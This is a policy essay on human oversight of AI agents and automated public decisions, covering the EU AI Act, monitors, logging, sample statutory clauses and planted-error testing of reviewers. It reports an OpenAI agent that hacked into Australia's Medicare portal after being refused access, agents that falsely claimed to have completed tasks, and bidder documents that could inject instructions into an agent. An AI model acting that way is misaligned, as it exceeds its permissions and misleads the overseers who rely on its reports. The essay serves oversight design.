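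She would do better to check four points in each purchase: the specification, the bids, the order and the payment. At 20 minutes each, these 2,000 checks would take about 667 hours a year. She would miss some errors in the other actions, but she would have time to read what she approved.

Waiting for approval also creates pressure to drop the checks. Nannini and colleagues propose that software identify which of the agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval, and pause only those. While the official considers the laptop order, the agent could continue collecting bids for office chairs. Once she decides, the software would reassess the paused steps before carrying them out, since a price or delivery date might have changed.

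An agent that asks the official for 400 approvals also produces 400 records with her name on them. Those records could make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### What Article 14 takes for granted

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system, override its output and stop it safely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this assumes two things that are often untrue of agents: that the overseer can follow the relevant behaviour as it happens, and that someone can halt or reverse it.

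Following an agent's work is hard when the agent acts faster than a person can read, or when several agents pass work to one another. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it. Software can stop an agent automatically, but its designers must specify the danger signs in advance, and the agent may meet situations they did not foresee. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one. For example, if an official stops a purchasing agent after it has placed an order, the agency still has a contract and now has nobody arranging the payment.

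This criticism is strongest for agents that run freely. The agency can limit the harm a purchasing agent could do by keeping it from using a bank account until an official approves the connection. Nannini and colleagues accept that Article 14 fits such an arrangement. They note that it requires intervention only where "appropriate and proportionate", so reviewing actions afterwards can be enough when the remaining risk is acceptable. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk, a person must be able to intervene before it happens. On this reading, Article 14 permits agents, but the provider has to build in points where a person can stop them.

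The laptop purchase may fall outside Article 14 anyway. The Act's list of sensitive uses does not include ordinary purchasing, and Nannini and colleagues expect a finance agent to count as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. But the article could still cover a general-purpose agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such a system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other documents indicate that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

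### Duties that fall between companies

Even where the Act applies, Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider must build in or specify oversight measures. The deployer is closest to what the agent does, but in their view the deployer's duties do not clearly require it to set up a complex oversight arrangement.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) read the same duties more broadly. They think the deployer's duty to use an agent according to the instructions could include writing the agent's limits. The Act's wording allows either reading, and the courts are unlikely to settle the question soon because the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

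A deployer that writes detailed limits also takes a legal risk. If it substantially modifies a high-risk system, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether setting an agent's limits could count as such a modification. If it did, the benefits agency would be safer leaving the default settings alone, even though a legislature should want it to set detailed limits.

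Other companies have no clear role under the Act. The purchasing agent might rely on a model from one company, software from another and a supplier database from a third. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which nobody sees the whole risk or is responsible for it. The database company is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make it share information. If the agent pays a fraudster because the database contained false bank details, the three companies and the agency may each hold part of the evidence.

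Buyers often lack basic safety information too. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that fewer than 20 per cent of agent developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10 per cent reported external safety evaluations.

### Setting limits before the agent runs

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. They call this anticipatory oversight. The person in charge writes down the conditions under which the agent may work, the agent works within them, and the person then examines the results and revises the conditions. The written conditions, which they call a "normative agenda", have four kinds of content. For the purchasing agent they might look like this:

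- The purpose is to buy 60 suitable laptops by the end of May, with reliability taking priority over speed.
- The authorisation boundaries let the agent contact registered suppliers and spend up to €50,000 in total, but not split an order or share one bidder's prices with another.
- The considerations for cases that no rule settles include fair treatment of small suppliers and the cost of repairs.
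- The escalation triggers return control to an official if a supplier changes its bank details, fewer than three firms bid, or a system refuses the agent access.

The agency could first test a draft in a simulation. After the first simulated month, an official might find that every invitation went to large national suppliers, although the agent had a plausible reason for each one. Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned with patterns like this. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's diary and has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but most of those meetings are with students she supervises. The remedy is to make the neglected commitment explicit and run the agent again.

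They also set out who should answer when something goes wrong. If the official wrote careless limits or never examined the results, it is fair to blame her. If the software ignored reasonable limits, the provider must answer for it. If everyone did their job and a supplier was still harmed, the official owes the supplier an explanation but does not deserve blame. More than one party can owe a full explanation, so the official cannot avoid giving hers by blaming the provider. This is an account of moral responsibility and does not determine who pays compensation.

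Baum and colleagues admit that the paperwork could create an illusion of control. The agency might write excellent limits and file a monthly inspection report, yet never change anything. The work also takes time and attention, and an employer that adopted an agent to save on staff may not provide either.

For a public body, the biggest gap is that Baum and colleagues deliberately limit their account to one person supervising agents, rather than an institution. In the benefits agency, a director sets the budget, a procurement officer writes the limits and an accountant inspects the payments. The account does not settle which of them owes the supplier an explanation. The researchers also suspect that current agents do not follow such limits reliably enough or make their behaviour easy enough to inspect. Baum and colleagues would delay the use of a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it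 depends on these abilities.

### Permissions the agent cannot exceed

A model may or may not follow a written instruction such as "do not spend more than €50,000". Nannini and colleagues therefore want the software around the model to enforce permissions. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything, whatever its instructions say. The purchasing agent's payment connection should likewise reject any transfer that takes total spending above €50,000. If the agency set a cap on the total spent without a signature, the same kind of check would also catch the eleven small orders.

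They add that an agent should never have more access than the person who asked it to do the work. They also say it should receive credentials only for the action it is about to take, so the agency would not leave it permanently logged in to the bank.

Permissions can also vary with the stakes and how easily the action can be reversed. The agent could search for suppliers without asking, send a routine question and record it, and wait for a person's approval before signing a contract. Nannini and colleagues would go further and assess each action separately, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks. A payment of €800 to a long-standing supplier could go through automatically, while a payment of €48,000 to a bank account added yesterday would need approval from someone authorised to spend that much. According to their paper, no existing enforcement system fully assesses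 actions in this way.

An agent with tight permissions can still misuse the access it has. It may, for example, treat text in an outside document as an instruction. A purchasing agent reads documents from bidders, who have an interest in influencing it. Nannini and colleagues report that existing defences reduce this problem but do not prevent one compromised tool from affecting others. The agency therefore still needs a person involved at the points where a mistake would be expensive.

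### Automated monitors and human escalation

Software can monitor all 400 actions and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of the 200 wrong actions each year and raises false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the correct ones. It would pass about 1,160 cases a year to the official, fewer than five per working day, and roughly one in seven would be a real error. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take her about 193 hours, a much better use of her time than reading 200,000 requests, although the monitor would miss 40 errors a year.

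Anthropic has tried using one AI agent to supervise another. In a first experiment, its model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a second attempt with better models and better oversight tools, including another AI agent that acted as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic changed the models and the oversight tools together, so the experiment does not show how much the supervising agent helped. It does show that a system that works well with one group of people can fail with another.

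Capable models are becoming harder to monitor, so a monitor that works today may not work on next year's agent. An agency should also verify what happened without relying on the agent's account. In one study that Nannini and colleagues cite, agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the computer system showed that they had not. A monitor for the purchasing agent should check the bank's records before accepting that a supplier has been paid.

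The benefits agency would also have to compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour when first tested. An agent that stores memories or finds new ways to combine its tools can change without anyone installing an update. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that investigators can distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

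### Records that can support a finding

Suppose the agent pays €48,000 to a fraudster, and the log reads "11:02, payment sent, permitted". This entry proves that the payment happened, but not that anyone could have stopped it. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that many agent logs have this weakness, even if nobody can tamper with them.

Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an official had validly authorised a payment. Answering such a question requires a record of the legally relevant category of each event and how the events are related. A log that lacks either can raise suspicion but is not enough to answer the question.

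| Question about the purchase | What the log must also contain |
|---|---|
| Could a human have stopped the payment? | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had to act |
| Was the agent authorised to make it? | Who gave permission, what it covered, and whether it was still valid at 11:02 |
| Did one bidder's confidential price reach another bidder? | Which information was confidential, and whether the outgoing message was derived from it |

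The last question shows why more logging is not always better. The agent is allowed to read firm A's bid and to email firm B to ask for a lower price. Even if the agency stored every action for ten years, it could not detect a breach without a record that links the content of the email to the bid.

These records matter as much for the official as for the victim. They would protect the official from unfair blame if she had only two seconds to stop the payment, but they would also show if she had two hours and ignored an alert. Nannini and colleagues similarly want a record of what the agent proposed, how the system assessed the risk, whom it notified, what that person decided and why, and what happened next.

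Janssen's criterion is a minimum, because a record can contain everything he asks for and still be false or incomplete. No log captures what a person copies from one screen to another. He plans to test the idea by giving expert panels the same cases with three kinds of record, but has not yet published results. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and he thinks a bare log might satisfy part of that duty without providing evidence that oversight was possible.

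### The Medicare breach

These measures help the organisation that runs the agent more than they help outsiders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was neither the agent's provider nor its deployer. It had no stop button and no access to the agent's logs, and it did not notice the intrusion, so it depended on OpenAI to tell it.

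The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian Parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, and according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. An official could have given the same instruction without foreseeing a break-in. A rule that the agent must stop when it is denied access would have prevented the break-in, provided that something outside the model enforced it.

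| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

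The weakness in the portal was still there when staff confirmed it in September, so for almost three months someone with worse intentions could have found it. The government could not investigate or warn other agencies during that time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within 48 hours of identifying the incident, as California's November proposals would require for critical incidents, Australia would have known by 14 August, at least 27 days earlier. The 54 days before that would have remained, because OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A deadline that starts on discovery doesn't make companies find incidents sooner, and may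 even give them a reason not to look. A legislature would therefore need to combine the deadline with a duty to monitor agents while they run.

A reporting law should also name a government contact point that someone always watches. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, although the agency had a 24-hour security centre. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The law should require the company to answer technical questions soon after the first alert, too. Fortune reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

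OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament and described new internal measures, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This does not yet commit the government to a particular deadline. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans to create an AI safety regulator. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government's new AI laws are due to start in 2027 and may require companies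 to report breaches by their systems.

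## Writing the role into a statute

Australia, like any country planning such a law, now has to turn complaints about the Medicare breach into duties that a court can enforce. "There must be effective human oversight" would be hard for a court to apply, because it doesn't specify who must do what or how to check afterwards whether they did it. A drafter can start from one harm, such as the benefits agency refusing people whose payslips its system misread, and ask who could notice the error in time. The drafter then has to work out what that person would need and what evidence would show that they had it.

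### Choosing the form of oversight

A legislature can choose among six forms of oversight. The table shows the kind of use that suits each.

| Form | How fast is the decision? | Can anyone see the error? | Can the harm be undone? | How high are the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case decision | It can wait for a person | Yes, in the individual file | Not easily | High |
| Live monitoring | Fast, but with time to step in | Yes, while the system runs | Only if someone stops it early | Medium to high |
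| Review on request | Any speed | Yes, by the person affected | Yes, if the review is quick | Low to medium |
| Audit | Any speed, in large numbers | Only by comparing many cases | Mostly, by reopening cases | Any |
| Prior approval | Too fast for anyone to step in | Yes, in tests before use | No | High |
| Prohibition | Any speed | No, not even in tests | No | Very high |

Having a person decide each case suits benefit refusals, because the decision can wait a few days, a caseworker can often spot the mistake by reading the payslip, and a wrongful refusal can lead to an eviction that is hard to undo. Automatic braking in a car leaves nobody time to step in, so the law has to rely on approval before the car goes on the road, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does. A system that scores job applicants may need an audit as well as review on request, because a rejected applicant cannot see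 that people with her accent score lower.

Most serious uses need more than one form of oversight, and the right mix can change. Once the benefits system makes few errors, for example, reviewing every refusal can add more mistakes than it removes. Audits and quick reviews on request might then protect claimants better.

### Design, procedural and performance duties

A design duty specifies what the system must be able to do, and most of Article 14 of the AI Act consists of such duties. An inspector can test a stop button before anyone buys the product, but the test does not show whether staff will dare to press it.

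A procedural duty specifies steps that an organisation must take. For example, US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require laboratories that examine cervical smears to have a qualified person recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases that a screener has passed as negative. The rechecked cases must include some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish the recheck before it reports the results.

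A performance duty specifies a result. Under the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*, the same laboratories must ensure that everyone who examines these smears takes and passes a test at least once a year. This duty has existed for decades, so legislators have a precedent for imposing one on human reviewers.

Procedural duties are easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to read the records, but an organisation can go through the steps without achieving much. Vague duties are worse. Under British law, for example, the test is whether human involvement in a decision was "meaningful", and the data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), has found evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently.

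Performance duties need cases with known right answers. There is usually a known answer to whether a claimant's payslips match her declared income, but not to whether a rejected applicant would have made a good manager, so a hiring law has to rely more on procedure. For the benefits agency, a sensible law would put design duties on the provider and procedural duties on the agency, then use a performance duty to check that the procedures work.

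### Appointing someone who can do the job

The sample clauses that follow are for a deployer. "Prescribed" means that regulations fill in the detail.

The law can let the deployer choose its overseers or give the choice to an outside body. Outside appointment makes overseers more independent, but it would be slow for an agency that needs several caseworkers and replaces them often. If the deployer chooses, it may pick someone who already has a full-time job, or hire a contractor and blame the contractor later.

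> 1. The deployer must appoint each overseer by name and give them no other work during oversight hours. The deployer remains responsible for oversight that a contractor carries out.

A legislature can require overseers to hold a professional licence, take a course or pass a test. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work (jobs such as food delivery that people get through an app) uses more general wording. It requires overseers to have "the competence, training, and authority necessary to exercise that function", as quoted in the National Law Review. A company could try to meet this requirement with an hour of video and a certificate. A test is harder to fake, especially if the overseer has to judge cases without the system's recommendation, as the EDPS checklist suggests.

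> 2. A person may act as an overseer only if, in the past 12 months, they have decided a prescribed set of cases without the system's help and reached the prescribed standard.

### Information and time

A drafter can list the documents an overseer must see or require access to everything the system used. A list goes out of date, while full access may make a decisive document, such as a payslip, hard to find. Either way, the duty to review this material has to cover people who are refused. The ICO describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

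> 3. Before confirming a decision against a person, the overseer must examine the evidence the system used and anything the person has submitted. The deployer must make both available from the screen where the overseer decides.

The second sentence closes a small but effective loophole, which is to keep the evidence in another program that takes ten minutes to open.

"Sufficient time" is the weakest way to write a time rule. A minimum number of minutes per claim is more definite, but it wastes time on easy claims, and a reviewer can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. A daily cap on the number of claims lets her spend five minutes on an easy claim and forty on a hard one.

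The American smear rules have a well-designed cap. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must not use that number as a performance target. The 100 slides include any examined for another laboratory, so a screener can't exceed the limit by taking a second job. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecks of her work, and reconsiders it at least every six months.

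Legislators can also cap how long an overseer must concentrate without a break. Staff who screen cabin baggage in the EU should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch and then stop for at least ten, according to a rule quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. The word "normally" leaves a loophole, because a busy airport can claim an exception.

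> 4. An overseer must not decide more than the prescribed number of cases in a day across all employers. The deployer must not use that number as a target.

The regulations would have to define a case. Otherwise the agency could count a family's five claims as one.

### Power to act, and protection for using it

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A clause that gives an overseer a power therefore also has to stop managers from taking it away.

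A statute can easily let an official override one output, but the power to pause the whole system is more dangerous because one anxious caseworker could delay thousands of payments. For benefits, the law can avoid this delay by letting caseworkers pause refusals while payments continue.

> 5. An overseer may reject or change any output. An overseer who suspects a fault affecting several people may pause all decisions against claimants. Nobody may require an overseer to ask permission first. Only the officer named under clause 8 may end the pause, and that officer must give written reasons for doing so.

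Overseers will rarely use these powers if they could lose their jobs for it. Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, explains that the platform work directive gives them special protection from adverse treatment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A ban on dismissal alone would be too narrow, because a manager can instead fail to renew a contract or assign someone the worst shifts. The overseer would also struggle to prove the manager's motive.

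> 6. If a deployer treats an overseer less favourably within 12 months of an override or a pause, the deployer must prove that the override or pause was not the reason.

This presumption is broad. The benefits agency's reviewers make about 850 overrides a year, so it would protect them all the time, including any who were bad at the job. The agency would need good evidence to remove an incompetent reviewer, and the test results under clause 2 could provide it.

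### Records, and a template for them

An auditor can't tell from a log of outcomes alone whether the reviewer considered the case. The auditor also needs to know what the reviewer saw, how long she had and why she decided as she did. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons. The benefits agency should also record why reviewers accept the system's output.

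Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting how an agency means its oversight to work, which records of individual cases do not show. They have tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that filling it in properly takes people with knowledge of the work, the technology and AI governance. A legislature could require deployers to complete the template before launch. Its oversight and process parts need separate entries for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

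| Part of the template | What the deployer describes | A possible entry for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Task layer | The task and its risks; the system's inputs, outputs and known failures; the staff who use it; the rules they work under | "The system often misreads payslips from people with two jobs." |
| Oversight layer | The purpose of oversight; the warning tools and how they can fail; the overseers' skills and authority; the limits on resources | "Each reviewer decides at most 20 refusals a day and can pause all refusals." |
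| Oversight process | What overseers monitor and how often; how they assess risk, decide and intervene | "Three overrides for the same reason in one week go to the senior officer that day." |

The template also covers overseers' intentions, meaning the goals and priorities that guide them. An agency will write that its overseers intend to protect claimants. A statutory version should instead cover the targets, bonuses and scorecards that apply to overseers, which an inspector can check.

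> 7. Before using the system, and after every significant change to it, the deployer must publish a description of its oversight in the prescribed form. For each case it must record what the overseer saw, how long they had, what they decided and why.

A good description still does not show that the oversight is good, because an agency could hire a consultant to complete the template well and never look at it again.

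### Reporting, sanctions and a review date

Overseers can report to the claims manager, the head of the agency or the regulator. The claims manager is closest to the work but is usually under pressure to cut costs. A regulator is more independent but may receive thousands of reports it cannot investigate. Whoever receives the reports needs the power to act on them. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

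> 8. Overseers report to a named senior officer who can suspend the system and is not responsible for savings or processing targets. The officer must answer each report of a suspected fault in writing within 14 days and send the regulator a copy.

A fine is the easiest sanction to write, but fining a public agency mostly moves money from one public budget to another, and the claimant receives none of it. The platform work directive does more for the individual. According to Equinet, if a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. A benefits law could go further and cancel the agency's refusal of benefits.

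> 9. A decision against a claimant has no effect unless an overseer has examined it under clause 3 and within the limit in clause 4. The deployer must pay the claimant until it makes a valid decision.

This removes the financial reward for skipping the review. It applies only to the two breaches that matter most, because otherwise a missing log entry could require the agency to pay thousands of people who are not entitled to the money.

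A law can expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or it can stay in force and require a review. Expiry puts more pressure on ministers, but claimants could lose their protection if a crowded parliamentary timetable delays renewal. The platform work directive stays in force and requires a review by 2 December 2029, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024). If a clause only requires a review, ministers can comply with a few pages of reassurance, so the clause should specify what the review must contain.

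> 10. Within three years, the minister must publish an independent report on this Act. The report must give overseers' hit rate and false override rate for each year.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

Reporting a hit rate requires knowing which refusals were wrong. A tester can place known errors among the real cases and count how many the overseers catch. Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows an image of a whole bag containing a weapon, and afterwards tells the screener whether she found it.

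The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected hit rate, m is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the hit rate is near 40 per cent and the regulator wants a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05², or about 370. Halving the margin would quadruple n.

If the agency spread 370 planted errors over a year, they would make up less than 4 per cent of the files its two reviewers saw. The result would be precise enough to judge the agency but less precise for each reviewer, because 185 planted errors each would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

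The tester also needs the false override rate. The most efficient way to estimate it is to have experts rework a random sample of real overrides. If they rework 200 of the year's 850 overrides and find that 53 per cent were mistaken, then about 450 of the 9,000 correct refusals were wrongly overturned, a rate of 5 per cent, give or take 0.7 of a percentage point. Reaching the same precision by planting correct refusals would take more than 3,000 files.

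The reviewers would spend about 123 hours on the planted files at 20 minutes each. If experts spent an hour confirming each planted error and an hour on each of the 200 overrides, that would add 570 hours. The whole test would then require about 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly a fifth of the time the agency spends on review. A small office could not hide 370 errors among 200 applications a year, so a regulator would have to pool results from offices that use the same system.

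The law also has to settle what happens when the result is close. Suppose the regulations require a hit rate of at least 40 per cent. If the agency passes or fails on the measured rate alone, reviewers whose true rate is exactly 40 per cent will fail about half the time by chance. If the law gives the agency the benefit of the doubt, the agency fails only when its reviewers catch fewer than about 130 of the 370. If the law gives claimants the benefit of the doubt, the reviewers have to catch at least 167. Deciding who bears the uncertainty is a political choice that a drafter should not leave to a statistician.

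#### Harm to claimants and staff

Planted errors must never hurt a real claimant. The tester should use invented claims or old ones with the names removed, and the software should withdraw each test file before a letter goes out. Under the EDPS checklist, such exercises are acceptable only if they do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. Real claimants will still wait slightly longer, because reviewers spend time on the test files.

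Staff may reasonably feel spied on. The agency should tell them that they are being tested, though not which files are tests, and show them each result soon afterwards so they can learn from it. When a result is poor, the agency should first look for causes such as a confusing screen or too many files. One year's score has a margin of 7 points, so it is a weak reason to dismiss anyone.

A caseworker can often discover an error by phoning the claimant, but planted files also have the limitation that there is no real claimant to phone. The tester can hire actors to play claimants or plant only errors that are visible in the file. The second option is much cheaper, but it doesn't test the ability to find errors by talking to claimants, which is part of what makes human review worth having.

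#### Gaming the test

An agency that runs its own test can plant obvious errors, warn its staff, or use the same files every year. Aviation law addresses most of these problems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), the software must give no hint that a test image is coming, only authorised people can manage it, and a screener should not see the same whole-bag image again within 12 months. The aviation authority must regularly check that the images are realistic. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least a year. Britain also has an approved library of test images, which the government publishes in *Threat image projection (TIP) library software*, so airports do not have to create their own.

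The regulator should likewise choose the errors for the benefits test. Random audits are a better source of errors than successful appeals, which are convenient but over-represent people with the confidence to appeal. Even with audits, the test covers only mistakes that somebody has already discovered.

Planting errors also tends to make reviewers more vigilant, because people look harder when they find errors more often. If only 1 per cent of real refusals are wrong, planting 370 wrong ones raises the share of errors that reviewers see to 4.5 per cent. A short burst of testing would therefore make the agency's reviewers look better at catching errors than they normally are. Testing all year avoids this, because the extra vigilance becomes part of normal work, which also benefits claimants.

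> 11. Throughout the year, the regulator must place known errors, without marking them as such, among the cases that overseers review. If the overseers fall below the prescribed hit rate or exceed the prescribed false override rate, the deployer must correct the cause within three months or stop using the system for decisions against claimants.

### What to leave out of the Act

The legislature should itself decide who owes the duties, what powers and protection overseers have, and what happens after a breach. It should also require a caseload cap and a minimum hit rate, but leave the numbers to regulations because they will change with the technology. Codes of practice can cover matters on which good agencies may differ, such as how to train a new reviewer.

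The smear rules show why the numbers have to be adjustable. Regulators set the 100-slide cap long before machines could help to read slides. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first device that could do so in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day, and it later set a limit of 170 for a competing product, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. This flexibility was useful, but a technical decision about one product could double a screener's permitted workload.

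A minister under pressure to cut costs could do the same to a benefits reviewer. The Act could guard against this by letting ministers tighten the numbers on their own authority but requiring a vote and published test results before they loosen them. It should also set default numbers that apply until the regulations take effect, because otherwise the agency could start using the system with no cap.

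Technical standards suit details that engineers understand better than legislators, such as how an override function should behave. The European standards bodies are writing a standard on human oversight. They originally planned to include it in prEN 18229-1, which Nannini and colleagues describe as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. But the draft of prEN 18229-1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), issued in May, covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October.

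The table of contents of DIN's new draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that it is more specific than Article 14. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and how to test for automation bias. It deals separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For biometric identification, it covers how to keep reviewers independent of each other.

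A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so the committee that writes the standard decides much of what "effective oversight" means. Claimants' groups can comment on drafts, but few can afford to send someone to years of meetings.

According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the draft is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It includes a section on measures a provider can ask deployers to carry out. But a provider cannot decide how many caseworkers a benefits agency hires or whether their manager punishes them for disagreeing with the system. A legislature that wants to settle those matters has to do so in its own law.

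### A deployer that wants only a signature

Suppose parliament passes the eleven clauses, and the regulations cap each reviewer at 20 refusals a day. The agency's 10,000 refusals and 370 planted errors would take about 519 reviewer-days a year, so it would need 2.4 full-time reviewers instead of two. Its director thinks this is a waste of money and looks for the cheapest way to get a name on every refusal.

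| What the director tries | What stands in the way | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve refusals in batches | Clauses 3, 4 and 9: the refusals have no effect | Batches the agency records as separate reviews |
| The agency calls a refusal "closed for lack of reply" | Nothing in the eleven clauses | All of these cases, until parliament defines the term |
| Reviewers leave files open while doing other work | Clauses 1 and 11: the logs look fine, but the planted errors go through | Errors of kinds that the test leaves out |
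| Reviewers reject a few refusals at random to look busy | Clause 11: they catch few planted errors | Very little |
| The agency does not renew the contract of its most critical reviewer | Clause 6: the agency must prove another reason | Pressure that makes people leave by themselves |
| A manager warns staff which files are tests | Clause 11: the regulator runs the test without identifying the files | Files that staff recognise by their style |

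The second row shows that the sample law has a hole. It protects people from "a decision against a claimant" but does not define one. Michigan's fraud system and Robodebt both did much of their damage when people failed to answer a message, so the director could send an online query that few claimants will see and then close their files. The Act needs another clause:

> 12. A decision against a claimant includes any act or failure to act that stops, reduces or delays a payment, whatever the deployer calls it.

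With that addition, the regulator could soon identify reviewers who sign everything, because they would catch none of the planted errors. Reviewers with a true hit rate of 40 per cent would miss ten in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰), and at 370 planted errors a year, ten come up in less than two weeks. The regulator could therefore investigate without waiting for the full year's result.

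The director may conclude that real review costs too much and ask to run the system without reviewers. That can be reasonable, but it should require prior approval, audits, and a quick human review for anyone who objects. The agency would then have to publish how often the system is wrong and defend that figure itself, since it could no longer blame the caseworker who signed off.

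## What parliamentary committees can do

The twelve clauses would need a majority in parliament, ministers willing to set the caps and error rates, and someone to check a few years later whether the benefits agency obeys them. Much of this work falls to committees, small groups of members who examine a subject or a bill in more detail than the whole chamber can. Their main power is to get facts on the record, such as how many minutes a caseworker has for each refusal, and few of them can order an agency to change anything.

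### Four kinds of committee

Committees do four different jobs, and the same committee may do more than one of them. The table describes the UK Parliament.

| Job | What the committee can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into a subject | Call for witnesses and documents, and publish recommendations | Make the government accept them |
| Scrutiny of a bill | Change the wording by majority vote | Prevent the full chamber from changing it back |
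| Scrutiny of delegated powers | Warn that a bill gives ministers too much power, or that their regulations are flawed | Rewrite or block the regulations |
| Review of an Act in force | Call for evidence on how the Act has worked | Amend the Act |

Committees have the power to summon witnesses but cannot always make them attend. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. The House admonished him for contempt the following year, and a few months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, turned down the same committee, which could not compel him to attend while he stayed abroad. Committees also cannot formally summon ministers, although ministers usually come.

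Timing matters most with delegated powers, because members have much more influence while the bill that creates the power is still before them than once ministers make regulations under it. British ministers can already make regulations on what counts as "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Parliament can approve or reject such regulations but can hardly ever amend them, so members who dislike one sentence must accept it or reject the whole text.

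### From a complaint to a statute

Suppose a committee opens an inquiry into automated benefits decisions, and a caseworker writes that she has one minute to review each refusal. Once the committee accepts her evidence, nobody can sue her over it in a British court. The committee asks the agency for its timestamps, finds a median review time of 70 seconds, and recommends a legal limit on caseloads.

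The government has two months to reply. It accepts the recommendation "in principle" and introduces a bill that gives overseers "sufficient time". When the bill reaches its own committee, an opposition member proposes a cap of 20 refusals a day. The government uses its majority there to defeat the amendment, but the minister offers a compromise in which the Act requires a cap and regulations set the number. A delegated powers committee then points out that a minister could set the cap at 400. The minister agrees that both Houses must approve the figure, which is eventually set at 40.

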